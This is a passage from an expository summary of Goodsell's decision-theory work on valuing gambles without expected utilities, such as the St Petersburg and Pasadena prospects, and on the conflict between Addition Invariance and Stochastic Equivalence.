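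Goodsell defends the principles by arguing that a violation would mean something about outcomes matters besides their probabilities and relative spacing, and that nobody has identified what that could be. A total utilitarian could suggest distance from a natural zero, a world without any lives, but would have to explain why that distance matters only in gambles without an expected utility.

The principles do not imply that doubling a prospect's payoffs doubles its value. If it always did, a half chance of the doubled prospect, with 0 otherwise, would be as good as the original. The St Petersburg prospect is a counterexample. It has a half chance of paying 2. Otherwise, it pays 4, 8, 16 and so on with conditional probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, just as its double would. The St Petersburg prospect is therefore a fifty-fifty gamble between 2 and its own double, so by Stochastic Dominance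 it is better than a fifty-fifty gamble between 0 and its double.

Adding a constant is better behaved. Given the symmetries, a fifty-fifty gamble between p + b and 0 is exactly as good as one between p and b, however wild p is. To see why, mix each gamble with −p so that all three parts have probability 1/3:

- The gamble between p and b becomes p, b and −p. The parts p and −p balance, so together they are worth 0, and what remains is a 1/3 chance of b, worth b/3.
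- The gamble between p + b and 0 becomes p + b, 0 and −p. An even gamble between p + b and −p is symmetrical around b/2, so it is worth b/2. It has probability 2/3, which again gives b/3.

Independence implies that the original gambles are also equally good. In this sense, the sweetened St Petersburg prospect is exactly one unit better than the plain one.

### The alternating and symmetric St Petersburg prospects

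The symmetries determine how the alternating St Petersburg prospect, A, compares with a sure −1/2. A pays −2 with probability 1/2. Otherwise it pays 4, −8, 16 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which is A with every payoff multiplied by −2. So A is a fifty-fifty gamble between −2 and −2A.

1. Suppose A is better than −1/2.
2. Multiplying by −2 reverses the ranking, so −2A is worse than 1.
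3. By Independence, a fifty-fifty gamble between −2 and −2A is worse than one between −2 and 1.
4. The gamble between −2 and −2A is A itself, and the gamble between −2 and 1 is worth (−2 + 1)/2 = −1/2. So A is worse than −1/2, which contradicts the supposition.

Supposing that A is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so by Totality, A is exactly as good as −1/2. Without Totality, the two might be incomparable. The proof doesn't need L1 Continuity or assume that some outcome is exactly as good as A.

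Goodsell extends the method to any prospect that contains a negatively stretched copy of itself in this way. The method fails for positive stretching because too many prospects satisfy the resulting equation. For example, every simple prospect is as good as a 50% chance of its double.

The *symmetric* St Petersburg prospect pays 2ⁿ and −2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ each. Even combined with full Expected Utility Theory, DTU allows this prospect to have any value. Quadrupling the cutoff for gains raises its value from 0 to 1, and each further quadrupling adds another 1. Cutting off gains at t² and losses at −t makes the prospect better than every outcome. With the symmetries, however, it must be worth exactly 0, because negating the payoffs gives back the same prospect, so if it were better than 0 it would also be worse than 0.

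### Relative Expectation Theory

Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008 that we compare two prospects by the expected difference between their payoffs. Goodsell illustrates this with a coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 2 |
| X − Y | 4 | −2 |

The expected difference is (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so X is better. Ordinary expected utility gives the same answer here, because X's expected utility is 5 and the alternative's is 4. But the difference can have an expectation even when the prospects have none. The sweetened St Petersburg prospect always yields one unit more than the plain one, so the expected difference is 1 and the sweetened prospect is better. Relative Expectation Theory doesn't reintroduce the paradox of the first-toss and second-toss prospects, because the expected difference between those two is undefined.

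Given the symmetries, DTU implies this rule whenever the difference can take only finitely many values. The result about adding constants generalises to uneven odds, so a bonus of b with probability x is worth bx whatever it is added to, and we can count the differences one by one. For differences with infinitely many possible values, Goodsell proves that Relative Expectation Theory is equivalent to L1 Continuity, given DTU and the symmetries. Someone who rejects L1 Continuity because of the doubt about infinite sums can keep only the finite version of Colyvan's rule. Addition Invariance, which treats the difference X − Y as a prospect in its own right, is another way to derive the symmetries.

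Others have also defended Colyvan's rule. In *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, McCutcheon (2021) amended a version by Colyvan and Alan Hájek to make it a "conservative extension" of expected utility theory. But on its own, Colyvan's rule cannot compare a prospect that lacks an expected utility with a sure 0, because subtracting 0 leaves the same prospect.

### The Pasadena prospect

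Harris Nover and Hájek introduced the Pasadena prospect in 2004. It pays −(−2)ⁿ/n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its payoffs are 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …,

which adds up to ln 2, about 0.69, in this order. But the total depends on the order, and by rearranging the terms we can get any number. According to Hájek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations*, Terrence Fine showed that standard axioms allow any finite value for the Pasadena prospect, and even allow it to rank above a version that always pays more. Several proposals nevertheless agree on ln 2. Hájek counted six and called the agreement "hexangulation".

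Goodsell derives the same value from DTU, the symmetries and L1 Continuity. He compares the Pasadena prospect with a slightly worse one, which he calls Highland Park.

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | … |
| Highland Park | 2 | −4 | 8/3 | −16/3 | … |

Highland Park has the same gains as Pasadena, but each loss is larger. The expected difference is 1/2 + 1/12 + 1/30 + …, which equals ln 2 in any order because every term is positive. By Relative Expectation Theory, Highland Park is therefore worse than Pasadena by exactly ln 2. It remains to show that Highland Park is worth 0.

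Let Q be Highland Park conditional on a gain. Each loss in Highland Park is twice the gain just before it and half as likely, so Highland Park is a 2/3 chance of Q and a 1/3 chance of −2Q. If doubling Q's payoffs doubled its value, the values of these two parts would cancel. But doubling the payoffs of the St Petersburg prospect didn't double its value, so we need a proof that it does for Q.

1. Compare Q with a 1/4 chance of 4Q, and otherwise 0. Q pays 2 with probability 3/4 where the other prospect pays 0, an advantage of 3/2. Its remaining payoffs are each smaller than the matching ones, by an expected total of 3 × (1/3 + 1/15 + 1/35 + …) = 3/2. The expected difference is 0, so the prospects are equally good.
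2. Suppose Q were better than a half chance of 2Q. Doubling both and taking a half chance of each, we find that a half chance of 2Q is better than a quarter chance of 4Q. Then Q would be better than a quarter chance of 4Q, contradicting step 1. Supposing Q worse leads to the opposite contradiction, so Q is as good as a half chance of 2Q.
3. In Highland Park, we can therefore replace the 2/3 chance of Q with a 1/3 chance of 2Q. This leaves equal chances of 2Q and −2Q, and otherwise 0, which is symmetrical and so worth 0.

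The Pasadena prospect is therefore as good as a sure ln 2.

### Folding gains onto losses

The symmetries and L1 Continuity also yield a general formula, which Goodsell believes to be new. For each size z, take the probability of gaining at least z and subtract the probability of losing at least z. The *folded expected utility* is the area under the resulting curve:

∫₀^∞ [P(utility ≥ z) − P(utility ≤ −z)] dz.

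The name comes from folding the graph of the prospect at zero, so that gains cancel losses of the same size. The formula agrees with ordinary expected utility where that exists, and gives 0 for every symmetrical prospect. It applies only if the areas above and below the axis are both finite. The Pasadena prospect doesn't meet this condition, so it needed a separate proof.

The formula does work for Paul Bartha's Arroyo prospect (2016), which pays 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. This gives the same series as Pasadena, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …. Adding half a unit to every payoff makes them 2.5, −2.5, 4.5, −4.5 and so on. Each loss then cancels part of the gain of the same size, leaving a 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 chance of 2.5, a 1/12 − 1/20 = 1/30 chance of 4.5, and so on. These contributions add up to 1/2 + ln 2. Subtracting the half unit gives the Arroyo prospect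 a value of ln 2.

### Consistency

Principles this strong could easily conflict, so Goodsell proves that DTU, the symmetries and L1 Continuity are consistent together. He starts from a ranking by truncated expectations that ignores vanishing differences. It satisfies everything except Totality. (The manuscript's formula for truncation has the same slip as the dissertation's footnote.)

He then fills the gaps. Ranking a new pair of prospects also commits us to rankings of all its stretched, negated and mixed versions. This would lead to a contradiction if one combination of these operations, S, turned the new comparison into one that is already favourable in the existing ranking, while another, T, turned it into an unfavourable one. But then applying T after S would give a favourable comparison, and applying S after T an unfavourable one. This is impossible, because the order of the operations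 makes no difference. Each gap can therefore be filled without breaking the symmetries, and Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, guarantees a ranking with no gaps. As with DTU itself, the proof doesn't show how to write that ranking down. The values derived above hold in every ranking that satisfies the relevant axioms.

### Rival extensions

Kenny Easwaran's Weak Expectation Theory (2008) values a prospect by its average payoff over many plays. If the average becomes ever more likely to be close to a particular number as the number of plays grows, that number is the prospect's *weak expectation*. It exists only if the chance of a payoff beyond ±t shrinks faster than 1/t.

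| Prospect | Weak expectation | Folded expected utility | Value given DTU and the symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating St Petersburg | none | none | −1/2 |
| Symmetric St Petersburg | none | 0 | 0 |
| Pasadena | ln 2 | none | ln 2, with L1 Continuity |
| Arroyo | none | ln 2 | ln 2, with L1 Continuity |

If a further stability condition holds, Easwaran's stronger Principal Value Theory (2014) calculates expected value from payoffs within ±n, then takes the limit as n grows. Goodsell conjectures, but does not prove, that DTU, the symmetries and L1 Continuity together imply at least one of Easwaran's two theories. The result about Pasadena supports the conjecture. If these principles imply Weak Expectation Theory, they also face an objection from Alexander's *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (2011), which uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that weak expectations can be a very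 poor measure of a single play's worth.

Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, points out that extensions of expected utility theory often give no ranking even where the right one seems obvious. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, tests several of these extensions on the "Aquila game", a symmetrical gamble whose extreme payoffs are too likely for it to have an expected value. Wilkinson argues that the total value of the distant future may follow a similar distribution, skewed towards good or bad. Weak Expectation Theory cannot value the game. Relative Expectation Theory can compare it with a sweetened version, but not with a smaller chance of the same game, so it does not determine whether reducing the risk of extinction is an improvement.

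DTU with the symmetries can compare different chances of playing the same game. The symmetrical game is worth 0, so changing its probability makes no difference. A version skewed towards good outcomes is better than the symmetrical one by Stochastic Dominance, and so better than 0. Independence then implies that a higher chance of the skewed version is better than a lower one.

Wilkinson's preferred rule, Invariant Value Theory, gives the same answers by a different method. It trims equal probabilities from the best and worst ends of a prospect, takes the expected value of the rest, and finds the limit as the trimmed portions shrink. The version that handles all of Wilkinson's cases violates Independence. Wilkinson replies that any theory satisfying Independence must violate one of several other very plausible conditions. If so, Goodsell's theory violates one of them. The trimming rule has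 the advantage of being an explicit calculation, but the limit does not always exist. For the alternating St Petersburg prospect, the trimmed values keep returning to both −1/3 and −2/3, so Invariant Value Theory assigns it no value, while the symmetries imply a value of −1/2.

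## Should gambles be compared by their probabilities alone?

Under Stochastic Equivalence, only the probabilities of the various utilities matter, so the choice of coins is irrelevant. Relative Expectation Theory instead compares gambles by their difference in utility in each possible case. In "Adding Lotteries", Goodsell examines a principle that takes this idea further and conflicts with Stochastic Equivalence.

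Under the principle of *Addition Invariance*, X is at least as good as Y exactly when X − Y is at least as good as a sure utility of 0. To find X − Y, we subtract Y's payoff from X's in each state, where a state specifies how every coin lands. Relative Expectation Theory applies only if X − Y has an expected value. Addition Invariance applies even without one, because it treats X − Y as one more prospect to rank. The principle is equivalent to the claim that adding the same prospect Z to both X and Y never changes which is better.

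Goodsell adapts Addition Invariance from a principle that Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proposed in 2009. Under their *Coherent Indifference*, if X and Y are equally good, then X − Y is exactly as good as 0. The thought is that trading one gamble for another should be worth nothing to you if you are indifferent between them. Goodsell argues that anyone who finds this persuasive should also accept Addition Invariance, because if such a trade does have value, the gamble you receive must be better than the one you give up.

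### What Addition Invariance explains

Addition Invariance, when added to a base theory much weaker than DTU, implies Sure-Thing and most of the affine symmetry principles. Goodsell's base theory assumes only Preordering, Statewise Dominance, Totality for simple prospects, and that a 1/x chance of utility x, with 0 otherwise, is as good as a certain utility of 1.

Sure-Thing has a short proof. A gamble X is the sum of X₁, which pays out only if an event E occurs, and X₂, which pays out only if it doesn't. Y splits into Y₁ and Y₂ in the same way. If X₁ and Y₁ are equally good, then X is as good as Y₁ + X₂, so we can compare Y₁ + X₂ with Y₁ + Y₂ instead of X with Y. Subtracting Y₁ from both leaves only X₂ and Y₂ to compare.

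Goodsell illustrates the principle with an example from Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson about choosing between pizza and Chinese food. Suppose there is a tiny chance that a meteorite will end all life before dinner arrives and send everyone to Heaven for a St Petersburg number of days. Neither dinner then has a finite expected utility, but the meteorite contributes the same amount to both, so you can subtract it and choose the food you prefer.

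The symmetries are almost as easy to derive from Addition Invariance. Adding a constant to two prospects is a special case of adding a prospect. If X is at least as good as Y, subtracting both X and Y from each side shows that −Y is at least as good as −X. Doubling also preserves the ranking, because X + X is at least as good as X + Y, which is at least as good as Y + Y. The same method works for every whole-number multiple and, with Totality, for fractions. It doesn't seem to extend to irrational multipliers such as √2, so Addition Invariance seems to give slightly less than the full affine symmetry principles.

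It also gives Relative Expectation Theory when the difference between two gambles has finitely many possible values. If X − Y is 4 on heads and −2 on tails, we can cancel the loss against part of the gain, leaving 2 on heads and 0 on tails, which is worth 1. Adding L1 Continuity extends this to the full theory.

Goodsell considers four principles: Sure-Thing, the simple form of Relative Expectation Theory, invariance under adding a constant, and invariance under multiplying by a positive fraction. Without Addition Invariance, no two of them imply the other two, so anyone who wants all four must assume at least three.

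### The nickel and the dime

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that Coherent Indifference conflicts with Stochastic Equivalence. In Goodsell's version of the proof, someone tosses a nickel until it lands heads, which takes n tosses, and then tosses a dime once. There are three prospects:

- P pays 2ⁿ, however the dime lands.
- H pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the dime lands heads, and 2 if it lands tails.
- T pays 2 if the dime lands heads, and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it lands tails.

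| Tosses of the nickel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | … | n | n | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dime | heads | tails | heads | tails | … | heads | tails | … |
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | … | 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | … |
| P | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | … | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | … |
| H | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | … | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 | … |
| T | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | … | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | … |
| 2P − H − T | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | … | −2 | −2 | … |

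Each prospect has a 1/2 chance of yielding 2, a 1/4 chance of yielding 4, a 1/8 chance of yielding 8, and so on. Deriving the contradiction takes four steps.

1. By Stochastic Equivalence, P is as good as H, and T is as good as P.
2. By Coherent Indifference, P − H and T − P are each as good as 0, and so as good as each other.
3. By Coherent Indifference again, (P − H) − (T − P), which equals 2P − H − T, is as good as 0.
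4. But 2P − H − T is −2 in every state. If the nickel takes two tosses and the dime lands heads, for example, it is (2 × 4) − 8 − 2 = −2. A sure −2 is worse than 0.

Besides the two principles in dispute, the proof uses only transitivity and Statewise Dominance, which Goodsell thinks we cannot give up.

P and H are the second-toss and first-toss prospects from the two-envelope paradox, with the dime as the first toss. DTU ranks them equally, yet with the affine symmetry principles it also implies that P − H is worth exactly −1, so gaining P and losing H is as bad as losing one unit for certain. If the dime lands heads, P − H pays −2ⁿ, and if it lands tails, it pays 2ⁿ − 2. Without the −2, this would be the symmetric St Petersburg prospect, which is worth 0. Taking away 2 with probability 1/2 lowers the value by 1. Anyone who keeps Stochastic Equivalence and the symmetries has to accept this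 odd result.

Supporters of Addition Invariance have to say instead that P, H and T are not all equally good. Goodsell shows that the principle allows any one pair to be equally good, but not two pairs.

### The case against Stochastic Equivalence

Addition Invariance appeals especially to total utilitarians. Let Z be the total welfare in parts of the universe that you can't affect, and let X and Y be the welfare that your two options would produce nearby. The totals are then X + Z and Y + Z, so Addition Invariance lets you ignore Z when comparing the options. An average utilitarian can't reason this way, because whether an extra life raises the average depends on how well off everyone else is.

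Suppose that in the example of Ann and Bob, Bob lives in a distant galaxy, and we make the change in two steps, first replacing Ann's P with H and then Bob's P with T. Neither step changes anyone's chances, but together they add 2 to the total in every state, so at least one of them must have made a difference.

This drawback is smaller than it may look, because the example requires Ann's and Bob's payoffs to depend on the same coins. If Bob's payoff were independent of both P and H, the total would have the same probabilities whether Ann received P or H. Under Stochastic Equivalence, we could then ignore Bob too.

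Meacham writes in *Difference Minimizing Theory* that Lauwers and Vallentyne, in *Decision Theory Without Finite Standard Expected Value* (2015), reject Stochastic Equivalence because of the theorem of Seidenfeld and his colleagues and a related case that they credit to James Joyce. In Meacham's version of the case, you can keep a St Petersburg prospect or go double or nothing on a further fair coin toss. Stochastic Dominance ranks the St Petersburg prospect above a half chance of its double, so you should refuse the bet whether it is on heads or on tails. Yet in every state the original payoff is the average of the two bets' payoffs, so the original prospect is better than both of the bets it is an average of.

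Addition Invariance rules out the original being better than each bet. If it were, twice the original would be better than the sum of the two bets, but these are the same prospect.

### Goodsell's reasons for keeping it

To subtract one gamble from another, we need to know what both would have yielded, including the one not chosen. Suppose you can choose between a St Petersburg prospect and an otherwise identical one that uses a spare coin for the first toss. Stochastic Equivalence implies that they are equally good. To apply Addition Invariance, we need to know how the spare coin would have landed if you had chosen it. If it would have landed the same way as the original coin, perhaps because the same person would have tossed it in the same way, the difference between the prospects is 0 in every state. If the two results are independent, the difference has no expected utility.

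Goodsell thinks it is unclear which of these is right. In "Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin" (2022), he argued against inferring that something would have happened anyway just because your choice didn't cause it.

Goodsell concedes that Stochastic Equivalence can be hard to apply too. Even the slightest bias in one coin can make an infinite difference to a St Petersburg prospect's expectation, and we seldom know that two processes have exactly the same probabilities. But Addition Invariance also requires knowledge about untossed coins, and it adds little. Goodsell proves that every comparison it settles in the base theory also follows from Sure-Thing and the simple form of Relative Expectation Theory, which are both already part of DTU with the symmetries. This objection concerns only the usefulness of Addition Invariance, which could still be true.

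A second problem is that many sums of prospects may not exist. In Savage's framework, a fixed set of states determines what every prospect would yield, and any assignment of outcomes to states is a prospect. In real life, the results of our actions depend on the weather, other people's moods and much else, and there is no single list of states to add across. Goodsell therefore restates Addition Invariance in terms of what *would* happen. A sum of two prospects is a third prospect that would necessarily yield the sum of the utilities the first two would yield.

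If prospects are things you can do, such sums are rare. You may be able to go swimming or go shopping, but have no option that is certain to yield the combined utility of both.

Some sums would still be missing even if we instead counted every proposition as a prospect, including those nobody controls. Take a proposition that is true whatever happens, such as that it will rain or not rain. If it were true, things would go just as they actually will, so adding it to itself should give a proposition D that would yield twice the actual utility. But in any situation where D is true, D would yield the actual utility of that situation, which can equal twice itself only if it is 0. D could therefore only ever yield 0, so the actual utility would have to be 0 in every possible situation. Since it isn't, there is no such proposition as D.

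A supporter of Addition Invariance can restrict it to cases where the sums exist, but then Sure-Thing and the other principles no longer follow in full generality, and deriving them was the main attraction. DTU also idealises by assuming a rich supply of prospects, but comparing two gambles by their probabilities doesn't require a third prospect that matches them state by state.

### Decisions and news

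In his third argument, Goodsell distinguishes how good an action is as a decision from how good it would be to learn that someone will do it. Suppose a blessing at birth causes people to live piously and to go to Heaven, while pious living requires sacrifice and has no effect on who gets in. Learning that you will live piously is good news, because it indicates that you are going to Heaven, but choosing to live piously is a poor decision. Causal decision theorists, such as David Lewis, separate these two kinds of value, while evidential decision theorists, such as Jeffrey, treat them as the same.

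Addition Invariance makes sense only for the value of decisions, because it depends on what each option would have yielded in the same state. It has no obvious counterpart for the value of news, so no principle seems to compete with Stochastic Equivalence in that case. If we care about news only for how likely it makes each outcome, then two pieces of news that result in the same probabilities should be equally good.

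The two kinds of value normally differ only when an action is correlated with something it doesn't cause, as in the Heaven example. Bets on fair coins involve no such correlation, so the better decision should also be the better news. But Addition Invariance implies that P differs in value from H or from T. Suppose P differs from H, and an agent is equally likely to choose either, with her choice unconnected to the coins. Learning which one she chose doesn't change the probability of any outcome, yet one choice would be better news than the other. Goodsell finds this "hard to stomach".

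A supporter of Addition Invariance could reply that even simple bets on coins should be ranked differently as decisions than as news. Goodsell thinks this is probably their best reply, but considers it another serious drawback of their view. The argument will not persuade someone who already doubts that the value of decisions and the value of news should have the same structure, but it shows that rejecting Stochastic Equivalence for decisions has consequences elsewhere.

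### Meacham's compromise

Meacham considers Stochastic Equivalence close to a "Moorean fact", one more certain than any argument against it. If you care only about money, for instance, it is hard to see what could matter besides how likely each option is to leave you with each amount.

Meacham keeps the principle by allowing that some prospects cannot be ranked. Neither is better than the other, but they are not equally good either. He holds that neither P − H nor T − P can be ranked against 0. It doesn't follow that they are as good as each other, and in fact T − P yields exactly 2 more than P − H in every state. This blocks the second step of the proof.

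Goodsell describes two compromises of this kind. We can keep Addition Invariance and say only that, of two prospects with the same probabilities, neither is better. Or, like Meacham, we can keep Stochastic Equivalence and weaken Addition Invariance, so that X is not worse than Y exactly when X − Y is not worse than 0. Goodsell states that each combination is consistent, but the second, as he formulates it, is too strong to be consistent. Going double or nothing on the St Petersburg prospect is worse than keeping it, so the bet minus the original prospect would have to be worse than 0. Reversing the sign of that difference leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the original minus the bet would also be worse than 0. The bet and the original would then each be worse than the other, which is impossible.

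Half of the weakened principle, that X is worse than Y if X − Y is worse than 0, avoids this problem. But someone who accepts DTU with the affine symmetry principles can't accept even this half, because P − H is then worth −1 although P and H are equally good. Meacham's approach therefore suits people who already think that many gambles can't be ranked, and Goodsell notes that its appeal depends on how plausible that view is.

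Relative Expectation Theory already handles every difference that has an expected value, so only the unrestricted principle remains in dispute. Goodsell does not claim to refute that principle, and he proves that it is consistent with the base theory, even when Totality for all prospects is added. He concludes that the principle is attractive, but that the loss of Stochastic Equivalence is "likely too great to bear".
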